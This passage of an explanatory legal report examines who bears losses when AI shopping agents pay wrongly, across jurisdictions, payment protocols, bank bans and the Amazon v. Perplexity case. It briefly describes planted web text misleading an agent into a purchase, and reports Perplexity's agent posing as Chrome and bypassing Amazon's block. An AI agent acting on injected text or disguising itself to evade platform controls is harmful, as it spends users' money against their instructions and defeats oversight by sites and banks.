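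The bank will also have to suspend a payment if it has good reason to suspect fraud, and will bear the loss if it doesn't. Under the Regulation, an unusual order is not enough on its own. A ticket from an ordinary airline in Ana's own name would rarely arouse suspicion.

In version (c), Ana did not consent to the thief's purchase, so the bank must refund her. She would probably owe nothing, since she could hardly have noticed that someone had copied a login from her agent. She would owe at most €50 unless she had been grossly negligent. If the thief succeeded because the bank had relaxed authentication for agents, even gross negligence would not make her liable.

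### Ana's ticket in pounds

The UK copied PSD2 into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 before leaving the EU, and has kept most of it. If Ana lives in London and pays £1,150 with a debit card, her bank must prove that she consented and must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. After a theft, she bears at most £35 of the loss. The Regulations use the word "agent", but *PART 1 Introductory provisions* (2024) defines it as a person who acts for a payment company, not for its customer.

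In version (a), she would probably lose. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles most disputes between British consumers and banks, has often treated a payment as authorised when a customer gave someone else their card and PIN, even if that person spent more than the customer allowed, because the customer had given that person apparent authority. An ombudsman could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent, although a token with a limit would narrow the agent's apparent authority. As in the EU, she could also claim a refund if she had not consented to an exact amount and the price was more than she could reasonably have expected.

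If she paid by credit card, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 would apply. It generally caps her liability for misuse at £35, but allows the lender to hold her fully liable for use by someone who obtained the card with her consent. The American rule is similar. The Act also makes the lender liable for a seller's breach of contract on many purchases over £100, but this airline did not breach its contract.

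Britain's reimbursement rules for scam victims are more generous than the EU's. They cover bank transfers, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000. Freshfields suggests regulators might use these rules as a model for losses caused by agents. The rules would not currently help Ana in version (b), because they do not cover card payments and her money went to a genuine airline. If planted text had made her agent transfer £1,150 to the fraudster, she would have a better case, but she would still have to show that tricking her software counts as tricking her.

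The UK may be able to adapt its authentication rules faster than the EU. In its 2024 National Payments Vision, the government said it wanted the FCA to replace detailed requirements with a more outcomes-based approach. In March 2026, the FCA began letting firms set their own limits for contactless payments, but this doesn't help an agent that shops online. A wider reform could let a bank accept Ana's registered limit instead of requiring her to approve each price. Pinsent Masons notes that there is still no guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong seller or misinterprets the consumer.

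### India, China, Singapore and Australia

PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November, financial officials on opposite sides of the world asked how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Regulators in India, China, Singapore and Australia have written documents that bear on who would pay for Ana's ticket, but they had human payers in mind.

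India has gone furthest in building limits into the payment itself. Under the Reserve Bank of India's rules on recurring payments, a customer authenticates once, sets a maximum and receives a notice 24 hours before each charge. Later charges of up to ₹15,000 (less than $200) generally need no new authentication, and the limit is higher for a few uses such as insurance premiums. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the instant payment network UPI, has also introduced a way to set money aside for one seller, who can then draw on it several times. In October 2025 it announced a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay in which people could use this to shop through ChatGPT. An agent that misreads an instruction then can't spend more than the customer has set aside, though the customer has to choose the seller first.

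If somebody steals an Indian customer's details through no fault of hers or the bank's, she owes nothing as long as she reports it within three working days. If she shared her payment credentials, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank. The Reserve Bank set these rules in 2017 and announced a review of them in February 2026. If a bank treats saving a card with an agent provider as sharing credentials, it could apply the harsher rule to all three versions. Since April 2026, the Reserve Bank has required banks to compensate customers fully for losses from payments that did not meet its authentication rules.

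China ties liability to authentication even more directly. The People's Bank of China's 2015 measures cover balances that customers hold with payment companies such as Alipay. If a company checks fewer than two proofs of identity, the customer can spend no more than ¥1,000 a day from the balance, and the company must promise to cover any losses from fraud or similar risks in full. In other cases, the company must compensate the customer promptly unless it can prove that she caused the loss. In version (a), it would presumably argue that she caused the loss by giving her agent access. That argument would be harder to make in version (b), because a stranger wrote the text that led to the payment.

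Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on electronic payments, customers should not give their access codes to anyone. A customer whose recklessness was the main cause of an unauthorised payment bears the loss, but only up to any transaction or daily limit she agreed with her bank. A customer who followed the guidelines is fully protected against a thief only if the loss is S$1,000 or less. For a S$1,150 ticket, Ana would have to negotiate or complain. A separate industry code covers most card payments instead.

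The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's ePayments Code, which binds the banks that sign up to it, is closer to the American rule. A payment is not unauthorised if somebody made it with the customer's "knowledge and consent". Ana knew that her agent would buy a ticket, so the bank would probably win version (a), although she could argue that she neither knew about nor consented to this particular purchase. After a theft she would usually owe no more than A$150. If she had voluntarily disclosed a pass code, she could owe much more, though no more than her daily limit for any one day.

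Hong Kong and Japan rely more on industry commitments for online payments. Hong Kong's banks follow a code that their associations wrote and the monetary authority endorses. Japan's statute on stolen and forged bank cards covers cash machines, and banks extended similar protection to online banking through their association.

### Policy or wording?

Legislators and regulators in these jurisdictions all put most of the loss from theft on the bank. The customer's share might be $50, €50, £35 or A$150, but the differences hardly matter to someone who has lost $1,150. But a careless customer keeps her protection in the US and can lose it in Europe, India and Australia.

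The differences in version (a) come mostly from wording. Congress excluded payments by anyone to whom the consumer furnished her card, while the EU required consent to the payment. Both were thinking about relatives, thieves and shops. Nobody chose to give Spanish users of AI agents better protection than American ones. A court in either place could narrow the gap by how it interprets "person" or "consent".

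But some recent differences are deliberate. EU legislators considered but left out a test based on what the payer knew, though they will make every bank enforce the spending limits its customers set. Britain chose to have scam victims reimbursed, and China made payment companies liable for weak authentication. Spending limits are probably the easiest of these measures for other countries to copy, because they protect customers without making banks guess what customers told their agents.

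The table assumes that Ana never saw the final price, had set no limit with her bank, took reasonable care of her details and reported the payment promptly. Each ticket costs 1,150 in local currency.

| Place and payment | (a) The agent misreads her | (b) Planted text misleads the agent | (c) A thief uses the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, debit card | Ana | Probably Ana | Bank, except up to $50 |
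| EU today, card | Unsettled; the bank must prove consent | Unsettled, for the same reason | Bank, except up to €50 and often nothing |
| EU under the new Regulation, card | Unsettled | Unsettled, but Ana has a stronger case | Bank, except up to €50 and often nothing |
| UK, debit card | Probably Ana | Unsettled | Bank, except up to £35 and often nothing |
| India, card or UPI | Probably Ana | Unsettled | Bank, unless it shows that she shared her credentials |
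| China, balance with a payment company | Probably Ana, if the company proves she caused the loss | Probably the company | Company |
| Singapore, bank transfer | Probably Ana | Unsettled | Unsettled, because the loss exceeds S$1,000 |
| Australia, card or bank transfer | Probably Ana | Probably Ana | Bank, except up to A$150 |

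## What payment protocols and card-network rules can prove

Ana's bank has one good reason to refuse her a refund in version (a), which is that nobody sent it her $400 limit. Payment companies now want to send the user's limits with the payment as a signed record, so that whoever decides a dispute only has to compare the $400 Ana approved with the $1,150 the agent paid. A computer can make the same comparison before any money moves and refuse the purchase. If this works, courts will rarely have to decide what an AI agent is in law, because most disputes over authorisation will depend on what the record contains.

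The record depends on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, which shows whose key approved the record and that nobody has changed the record since.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the transfer should keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

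AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy and where, and a payment mandate, which covers how much it may pay. Each can start "open", as a set of limits, and the agent "closes" it by tying it to one order. The software vendor FARIGATE points out that this differs from the first version, which had separate mandates for intent, cart and payment. Many descriptions still use those names.

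AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a limited-edition pair of sneakers while the user is away:

1. The user asks for the sneakers. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, naming the shoe and the shop, and an open payment mandate, naming the shop and a maximum of $200.
2. The user sees both on an approval screen that runs on ordinary fixed code, without a language model, and confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The screen's software signs the mandates. They expire after an hour, and only this agent's key can use them.
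3. The agent asks the shop for the shoe. The shop sends back a signed order for one pair at $199, with 30-day returns.
4. The agent closes both mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a code calculated from the shop's order, so nobody can attach it to a different order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the user's card details, such as a wallet provider. That company checks the shop and the price, then releases a token for this purchase.
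6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the order against the user's limits and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
7. The processor checks the payment mandates again and puts the charge through. The user's bank can still decline it or ask the user to confirm.
8. The shop and the processor each send back a signed receipt.

If the price were $210, the purchase would fail at step 5. The wallet provider would return a signed error, and the agent would have nothing to pay with.

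This process suits Ana's flight less well. A $400 limit is easy to write, and it would stop the $1,150 ticket in versions (a) and (b). But version 0.2 has no standard limit that requires a ticket to be refundable. Her provider could define one, but an airline whose system didn't recognise it would have to treat it as unmet. The airline could then ask Ana to approve the ticket herself, which is safe but slow. The standard limit on items doesn't help either, because it needs a list of product codes and her agent hasn't found a flight yet.

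The thief in version (c) would gain much less. The agent never sees Ana's card number, so he would need the agent's signing key and an unexpired mandate. Even then, he could spend only within Ana's limits.

### Tokens that match the price

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, puts the limits on the payment token instead. Its *Delegate payment* specification restricts each token to one purchase at one shop, in one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The specification makes signing the request optional, but the payment company Checkout.com requires a signature in its version, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

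These limits protect Ana from the seller more than from her own agent. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total. If the agent chose a $1,150 ticket, it would create a $1,150 token, and the token would pass every check. The token would stop the airline from charging $1,300, and a thief could not spend it with another seller.

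ACP has had more success with its tokens than with shopping. OpenAI built it for Instant Checkout, a way to buy things inside ChatGPT, but narrowed it to product discovery in March 2026, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for open agent standards. *ACP*, a guide from the web-testing company Lumar, rated adoption in November as at the early-pilot stage and receding. The payment company Adyen supports ACP tokens, according to *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow*, and American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe's version now works with Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens. Shops are wary of "zombie integrations", which they build for one AI agent and find obsolete six months later, according to Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*.

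OpenAI's next attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, relies on the user's approval. It launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then supplies the token.

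Ana could have refused the $1,150 ticket, as with a European bank's approval request, but only if she had been available to respond. Her approval would also be strong evidence, since it would cover the exact purchase. Many people may prefer to keep the final decision. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money, even as the networks compete to set the standards.

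### Visa's and Mastercard's rules

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in late 2025. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes three signed parts that an agent presents to a shop. One shows that Visa has approved the agent, another links it to a customer profile, and the last covers the payment details. If the agent tries to spend beyond the user's limits, the system keeps a record and rejects the payment before the bank can approve it.

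By April 2026, Visa had also added agents to its main rulebook. Agents' purchases must pass Visa's identity checks and use a token issued by Visa. According to Goodwin, agent providers must also register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Visa's June plan for ChatGPT included spending limits, mandatory approval and a list of approved retailers, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers*. These requirements cover identity, control and evidence, but they don't obviously settle who pays when a registered agent buys the wrong thing.

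FBT Gibbons found that, as of April, Mastercard had not changed its public rulebook and was dealing with agents through products such as Agent Pay. A bank that handles a dispute over an agent's payment has to work from older rules on stored cards. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google. FStech's *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to develop open standards for agentic payments* says it is meant to let users set clear boundaries for an agent while keeping a verifiable record of what they intended. The FIDO Alliance says it is using Verifiable Intent and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as the starting point for common specifications, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. If the group succeeds, a shop may not need to support a separate record for each network.

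The networks' rules also depend on whether the customer or the shop starts a card payment. An agent's purchase fits neither category well, as with the European rules on mandates, and FBT Gibbons found no network rule that created a separate category for it. The category affects which authentication a shop needs and what the shop can prove later.

### Payment inside a web request

x402 has no card network behind it. It uses a web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"), that the web's designers reserved long ago for a purpose like this. The agent's signature on the stablecoin transfer shows that someone with the wallet's key approved this amount for this recipient. It shows nothing about the instruction the user gave the agent.

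The Machine Payments Protocol, a related standard from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, also allows running accounts. An agent locks up a deposit, sends signed vouchers as it uses a service, and settles later. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents' payments, judged this protocol the most mature in operation of those it compared in early 2026, and found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 at that time.

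| System | Who signs what | Limits it enforces | Can the user reverse a payment? | Who bears losses under its rules | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | User or agent provider signs the limits; shop signs the order; agent signs the purchase | Price, shop, items, dates, total budget | Depends on the payment method | AP2 has no rule | Few known deployments; now at FIDO |
| ACP | Signature on the token request is optional | One purchase, one shop, maximum price, expiry | By chargeback, for cards | Card network's rules apply | Shopping use receding; several processors support the tokens |
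| Visa's protocol and agent rules | Agent signs its identity, its link to the customer and the payment details | Those the user gave the provider | By chargeback | Often the shop | Visa cards work in ChatGPT Wallet |
| Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | A verifiable record of the user's intent | Those attached to the token or the record | By chargeback | Often the shop, under older rules | Mastercard cards work in ChatGPT Wallet; PayPal pilot |
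| x402 | Wallet's key signs a transfer to one recipient | The amount of that payment; the wallet may add others | No, unless the seller agrees | The payer | More than 100 million payments, mostly under ten cents |

### Chargebacks

A chargeback is the card networks' procedure for taking a payment back from a merchant. It is separate from any refund the law requires and covers both debit and credit cards. If Ana complains, her bank chooses a category from the network's list, such as fraud or goods that were not as described. Her bank reclaims the $1,150 from the airline's bank, which takes the money from the airline. The airline can accept the loss or send evidence that the charge was valid. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

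An agent's mistake doesn't fit the usual categories well. In version (a), Ana can't honestly report fraud, because she gave the agent her card, and she can't claim the ticket was misdescribed, because it matched the airline's description. She has a slightly better argument about the refund policy. Networks generally let a shop enforce a no-refund policy only if it disclosed the policy before the purchase. The airline disclosed its policy to the agent, and it is unclear whether that counts as disclosing it to Ana. Goodwin advises shops to show their terms to the user before the agent completes the transaction.

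Fraud claims are a bigger risk for shops. A shop usually bears the loss when a stolen card is used online. If it had the cardholder's bank authenticate the buyer, the loss normally moves to the bank, but an agent often can't complete that check. FBT Gibbons explains that the bank's system detects a request from a data centre with no typing or screen activity and requires a one-time code that the agent can't receive. The shop then either loses the sale or, where the rules allow it, accepts the payment without authentication and keeps the fraud risk.

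If Ana's signed mandate allowed $1,200 for any flight, the airline could use it to defeat her claim. If it allowed $400, her bank could use it against whichever company let the payment through. But AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others, including how long companies must keep the records and how a bank obtains them. The payment mandate goes to the wallet provider, the processor and sometimes the network. The checkout mandate, which covers what Ana wanted to buy, stays with the agent and the airline, so her bank may have to ask the airline for evidence to use against it. The specification describes automatic retrieval as a very useful future addition.

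### What Ana's signature proves

Ana's signature on a mandate shows that she approved certain limits. It doesn't show that the agent understood her, and under AP2 the agent drafts the mandate. Suppose she asks for a refundable flight for up to $400, and the agent drafts a mandate for any flight up to $1,200. She glances at the screen and signs with her thumbprint. The agent has made the same mistake as in version (a), but earlier, in a mandate that Ana then signed. The record therefore supports the airline, the bank and the agent provider against her.

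AP2 addresses part of this problem well. It is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent attacks like the one in version (b), so it treats every AI agent as a possible attacker. The agent must show Ana its interpretation of her request. Because the approval screen runs on fixed code, the agent can't show her one limit and have her sign another. If a web page later misleads the agent, the limits still cap her loss. This approach is more realistic than relying on agents to understand people, given that AI models failed 42.8% of runs in a shopping test by Visa (2026).

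The reply works less well for mistakes within the limits. An agent with a $400 cap can still buy a $390 ticket for the wrong weekend if nobody thought to specify the dates. Goodwin argues that no party can list every contingency in advance, and suggests that agents pause for confirmation when a shop or an amount is unusual. Asking users to review the terms of every purchase would reduce the risk further but make the product less attractive.

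Even a numeric price limit can be properly signed and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, if a program confuses dollars with cents. AP2 defines the maximum price in whole cents, yet one example in its documentation sets it at 100.50. Ana would catch such an error only if the approval screen interpreted the number as the wallet provider does and she read it carefully.

The signature may not be Ana's either. AP2 lets a user sign with a key linked to a credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets the agent provider sign with its own key to certify that the user agreed. The provider must keep the agent from accessing that key. This arrangement is simpler because Ana needs no credential. But if she later sues the provider, the main evidence of what she approved will be the provider's own statement. A court can accept a company's records about its customers, but it should give this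 statement less weight than a signature from a key that only Ana controlled.

### When the law doesn't ask about the limit

Proof of the $400 limit helps Ana only if the legal rule depends on that limit. Under Regulation E it mostly doesn't, because the bank can rely on her having given the agent access to her account, so she could prove the limit and still get nothing from her bank. In Madrid, the bank has to prove that she consented, so the same record could win her case. In either country, the record would be valuable in a claim against the agent provider, whose software broke her instruction.

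The airline may also never see the record. Under agency law, Ana has a better defence if the airline knew that her agent could spend only $400. AP2 puts the price limit in the payment mandate, which the airline's payment processor checks but the airline need not see. The airline could then say it didn't know the limit, and a court would have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counts as the airline's. Adding the price limit to the checkout mandate would avoid this argument, and AP2 already allows companies to define new limits.

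Network rules have a similar weakness, because Ana is not a party to them. A provider that follows Visa's rules will probably avoid Visa's penalties, according to Goodwin, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. A network also cannot reduce the refunds that consumer statutes guarantee. If a thief used Ana's debit card, a perfect audit trail in the airline's favour would not let her bank refuse the refund. It would only affect whether the bank could recover the loss from the airline.

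AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable. Networks could build on it by giving shops more protection in disputes if they check a signed mandate, much as they already do for shops that authenticate the buyer. A rule requiring the agent provider to reimburse any payment outside the mandate would help Ana more. Visa could make this a condition of registration without waiting for Congress.

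### Stablecoins and escrow

When an agent pays in stablecoins through x402, the user lacks the card networks' system of authentication and disputes, according to FBT Gibbons. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but this helps users little because most issuers do so only when a court or law enforcement agency asks. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin statute, covers issuers' reserves and redemptions but gives consumers no comparable right to dispute a purchase.

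A mandate can still stop a bad payment in advance, and AP2's developers have published sample code that combines AP2 with x402. Other designers propose escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the buyer gets what it paid for. Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents, uses a separate "evaluator" agent to decide whether the seller has delivered. Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker could compromise the evaluator too. The crypto exchange OKX has announced a protocol with escrow and dispute resolution, but Mao and colleagues found that its documents still described these features as forthcoming.

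The lack of chargebacks matters little for most x402 payments, because handling a dispute would cost far more than the few cents paid. It would matter a great deal for a $1,150 ticket, so Ana should let her agent buy flights only by card until escrow has a better record.

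## Can a bank or a shop refuse the agent?

Ana's agent can buy a flight only from an airline that allows agents, and it can move money at her bank only if the bank accepts its orders. In late 2026 several large companies began refusing agents. Whether they may refuse depends partly on the agent provider's legal category, which can give the provider rights as well as duties. A licensed payment firm in Europe can require a bank to carry out its customer's order, but no American licence gives an agent provider that right.

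### The October restrictions

Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States in September 2026. Within about a month, three of the country's largest banks had restricted outside agents, as Albu (2026) describes in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

| Bank | What it bars | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents in client accounts, until its own protective tools are ready | "Rogue agents", which could number in the thousands |
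| Citi | Outside agents that log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms | Protecting accounts and customers' information |
| Bank of America | It limits agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable | A human should approve money leaving an account, and customers may be unable to trace what an agent has moved |

All three still let authorised data companies read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The broker Charles Schwab announced a similar ban in the same week and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major banks were detecting and removing agents that had already got in. Under the new liability terms, a customer whose agent gets past these blocks may also be liable for its mistakes.

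The banks have also told regulators they are concerned that agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. Apollo's chief economist, whom Albu cites, warned that assistants could move the money into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn $400 a year at 4% instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

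None of this would have stopped Ana's agent from buying the $1,150 ticket, because it entered a card number on the airline's website and never logged in to her bank. The blocks matter most for agents that pay bills, transfer money or look for better savings rates.

### A right to data, but not to payments

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires a bank to give consumers their account information in electronic form when they ask for it. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one.

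In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that extended this right to companies the consumer authorises. The company had to get her signed permission, renew it every year and collect only the data it reasonably needed for the service she wanted. Banks had to supply the data for free. Banking groups immediately sued in Kentucky.

The banks' dispute with the data companies is largely about the word "representative". The banks read it alongside "trustee" and conclude that Congress meant someone with a close legal duty to the consumer, not any business whose terms she has accepted. Data companies reply that a consumer can choose who represents her, and that few people would use a right they had to exercise by hand. The CFPB reopened the question in the August 2025 notice that Clemens describes, and asked whether banks may charge for data. That October, the Kentucky court barred the bureau from enforcing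 the 2024 rule until it had finished reconsidering it. The order left the right in the statute but made access depend largely on contracts between banks and data companies. By then, JPMorgan had begun negotiating fees with those companies.

Under the banks' reading, a provider whose terms deny that it is the user's legal agent would struggle to claim access to her data as her representative.

Even the 2024 rule would not have let Ana's agent give orders to her bank, because Section 1033 covers only information. The rule did include the account details that a company needs to request a payment through the ACH network, but a bank's duty to honour such a request comes from network rules and its contracts. An agent with a right to data could see that Ana's savings earn almost nothing and find a better account, but it would then have to ask her to move the money herself.

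### Europe's licence to start payments

Under PSD2, a customer with an online payment account has the right to use a payment initiation service, a licensed company that sends payment orders to her bank. The bank must treat those orders like ones she gives directly, unless it has objective reasons not to, and it can't require the company to sign a contract with it first. UK law kept this right after Brexit.

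Suppose Ana's provider in Madrid held this licence. It would identify itself to her bank with a digital certificate and send an order to pay the airline. The bank would have Ana authenticate and then make the payment. The bank could deny the provider access only for reasons that related to unauthorised or fraudulent access and that it could support with evidence, and it would have to report the refusal to its regulator. A general fear of rogue agents would probably not be enough. Only licensed services have this right of access, so a Spanish bank may still turn away an unlicensed agent that logs in with Ana's password.

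To get the licence, a company applies to a national regulator, such as the Bank of Spain or the FCA. It must:

- have at least €50,000 in capital;
- carry insurance or a similar guarantee against claims over unauthorised payments;
- show that its managers are fit for the job, and that it can protect customers' data and handle security incidents;
- never hold the payer's money while providing the service.

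The regulator has three months to decide once the application is complete. An EU licence is valid in every member state, but the UK requires a separate one. A company that only reads account data needs registration and insurance but no minimum capital.

These conditions address much of what American banks complain about. For example, the insurance should enable a provider to repay a bank that has refunded a customer. Bank of America has to work out a comparable arrangement with each agent developer.

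There seems to be no prominent case of an AI company getting this licence to run an agent. Meta and Google have for years had subsidiaries with European e-money licences, which can include payment initiation if the regulator approves it. An agent provider can also work through a licensed firm, which is quicker and leaves that firm answerable to the bank. Licensed open banking companies could also build their own agents.

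Even a licensed provider usually needs Ana to authenticate each payment. Britain makes an exception for "sweeping", in which a customer authenticates once, sets limits, and lets a licensed company move money between her own accounts. In 2021 the CMA, a British regulator, decided that the nine largest banks must support sweeping, a service that American banks are keeping out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

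European payment law gives agents no right to access a shop. The main US case on this concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account.

Amazon requires agents to identify themselves. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that the company's agent, Comet, had passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that bypassed it within 24 hours, according to Amazon's court complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart.

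The legal question was whether the user's permission was enough or the platform's was also needed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even when users had chosen to share their logins. In March 2026 a district judge applied similar reasoning to Comet and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

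The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They therefore treated the user as the person who entered Amazon's computers, and found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

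The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, but they kept the ruling narrow. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent whose provider controls it more closely or whose servers contact the website directly. Many agents run on their provider's servers, so this exception could matter more than the rule. The decision also left Amazon free to bring contract and tort claims and to set terms of service for its users.

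MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court refused Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If the evidence shows that those servers dealt with Amazon directly, Perplexity could lose the factual basis for its win. The court has so far decided only whether to ban Comet while the case continues.

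The ruling removed one legal claim against agents but gave them no right of access. Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice that using an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

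Treating the user as the one who "accesses" the site could expose users to legal claims. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers instead. A bank could similarly argue that if Ana is the person who enters a website through her agent, she looks more like the person who initiates the agent's payments, which would make them authorised. The bank would still have to win that argument under the EFTA, because the court confined its holding to the hacking statutes.

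### Security or protected income?

Companies have good reasons to refuse an agent that doesn't identify itself. A bank that accepts one might be letting in a thief, and could then owe its customer a refund. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use but not read. Amazon can't check from outside whether this works.

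Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that resells meals under its own name, but weaker for a tool that helps customers use their own accounts.

The companies also have money at stake. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and sponsored listings have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. Amazon also offers Buy For Me, which buys from other brands' websites on behalf of Amazon customers. Early in 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. They could opt out, but Amazon holds Meta to a stricter standard. Among the banks, JPMorgan is building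 its own cash sweep, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley.

Both motives can be real, and which one decides a company's policy can't be inferred from its statements. Its treatment of safer agents is better evidence. A bank worried mainly about fraud should admit an agent that identifies itself, proves its mandate and has an insured provider, so fraud is a poor explanation if the bank still refuses. A bank that allowed agents to pay bills but not to move savings would also probably be protecting its deposits, because moving $1,000 to an account in Ana's own name at another bank is usually less risky than paying a stranger.

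Loss figures would help most. Banks could publish fraud and dispute rates for payments by agents and by people, and British banks could do the same for sweeping. Amazon could release similar figures for orders and stolen accounts. The Ninth Circuit, working from an early record, found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm weak. It also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

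On present evidence, banks are justified in refusing agents that log in with a customer's password, since even European law lets banks refuse them. They have a much weaker case for refusing every outside agent indefinitely. Congress could require banks to accept orders from licensed and insured providers, as the EU and the UK already do.

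## Who counts as holding or transmitting the money?

A company usually needs an American financial licence if it takes Ana's money and passes it on, but not if it only chooses her flight. Running a business that needs a licence without one can be a federal crime. An agent provider is harder to classify because it can decide where money goes without ever receiving it. FinCEN, the states and federal prosecutors apply different tests, so a company may need a state licence even if FinCEN regards its product as only software.

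### The federal definition

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the main US statute against money laundering. The Treasury's regulations under it, in eCFR's *General definitions*, define a money transmitter as anyone who accepts money, or value that substitutes for money, from one person and transmits it to another person or place "by any means". Stablecoins count as such value. Money transmitters must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious payments. Banks don't count as money transmitters because they have similar duties under other rules.

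An agent that enters Ana's card number on an airline's website accepts no money from her. But suppose the provider charges her card $1,150 and then pays the airline from its own account. It has now accepted money and transmitted it, so it needs an exemption. The regulations exempt a company that only:

- provides communication or network access that a money transmitter uses;
- processes payments for goods or services through a clearing system, by agreement with the seller;
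- moves money as an integral part of selling something else.

The provider does more than pass on messages, so it can't use the communication exemption. It can use the processing exemption only if it has an agreement with the airline, which it may lack if its agent found the airline minutes earlier. It could buy the ticket and resell it to Ana, but it would then be responsible to her as the seller. These exemptions suit companies that collect money for shops, while a shopping agent works for the buyer.

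A provider that offers Ana a prepaid balance may fall under separate rules on "prepaid access". One company in the arrangement has to register, and if none does, FinCEN looks for the one with "principal oversight and control". Signs of that control include setting the terms and directing another company to "initiate, freeze, or terminate" access. So a provider might have to register even if a partner holds all the money.

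Small balances can be exempt from the prepaid rules if the customer can't hold more than $1,000, or load or spend more than that in a day. The customer must also be unable to send money abroad, transfer it to other users or add money from outside the banking system. An agent with $200 for domestic shopping could stay within these limits, but one that needs to buy a $1,150 ticket would exceed them.

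### How FinCEN treats wallets and automated programs

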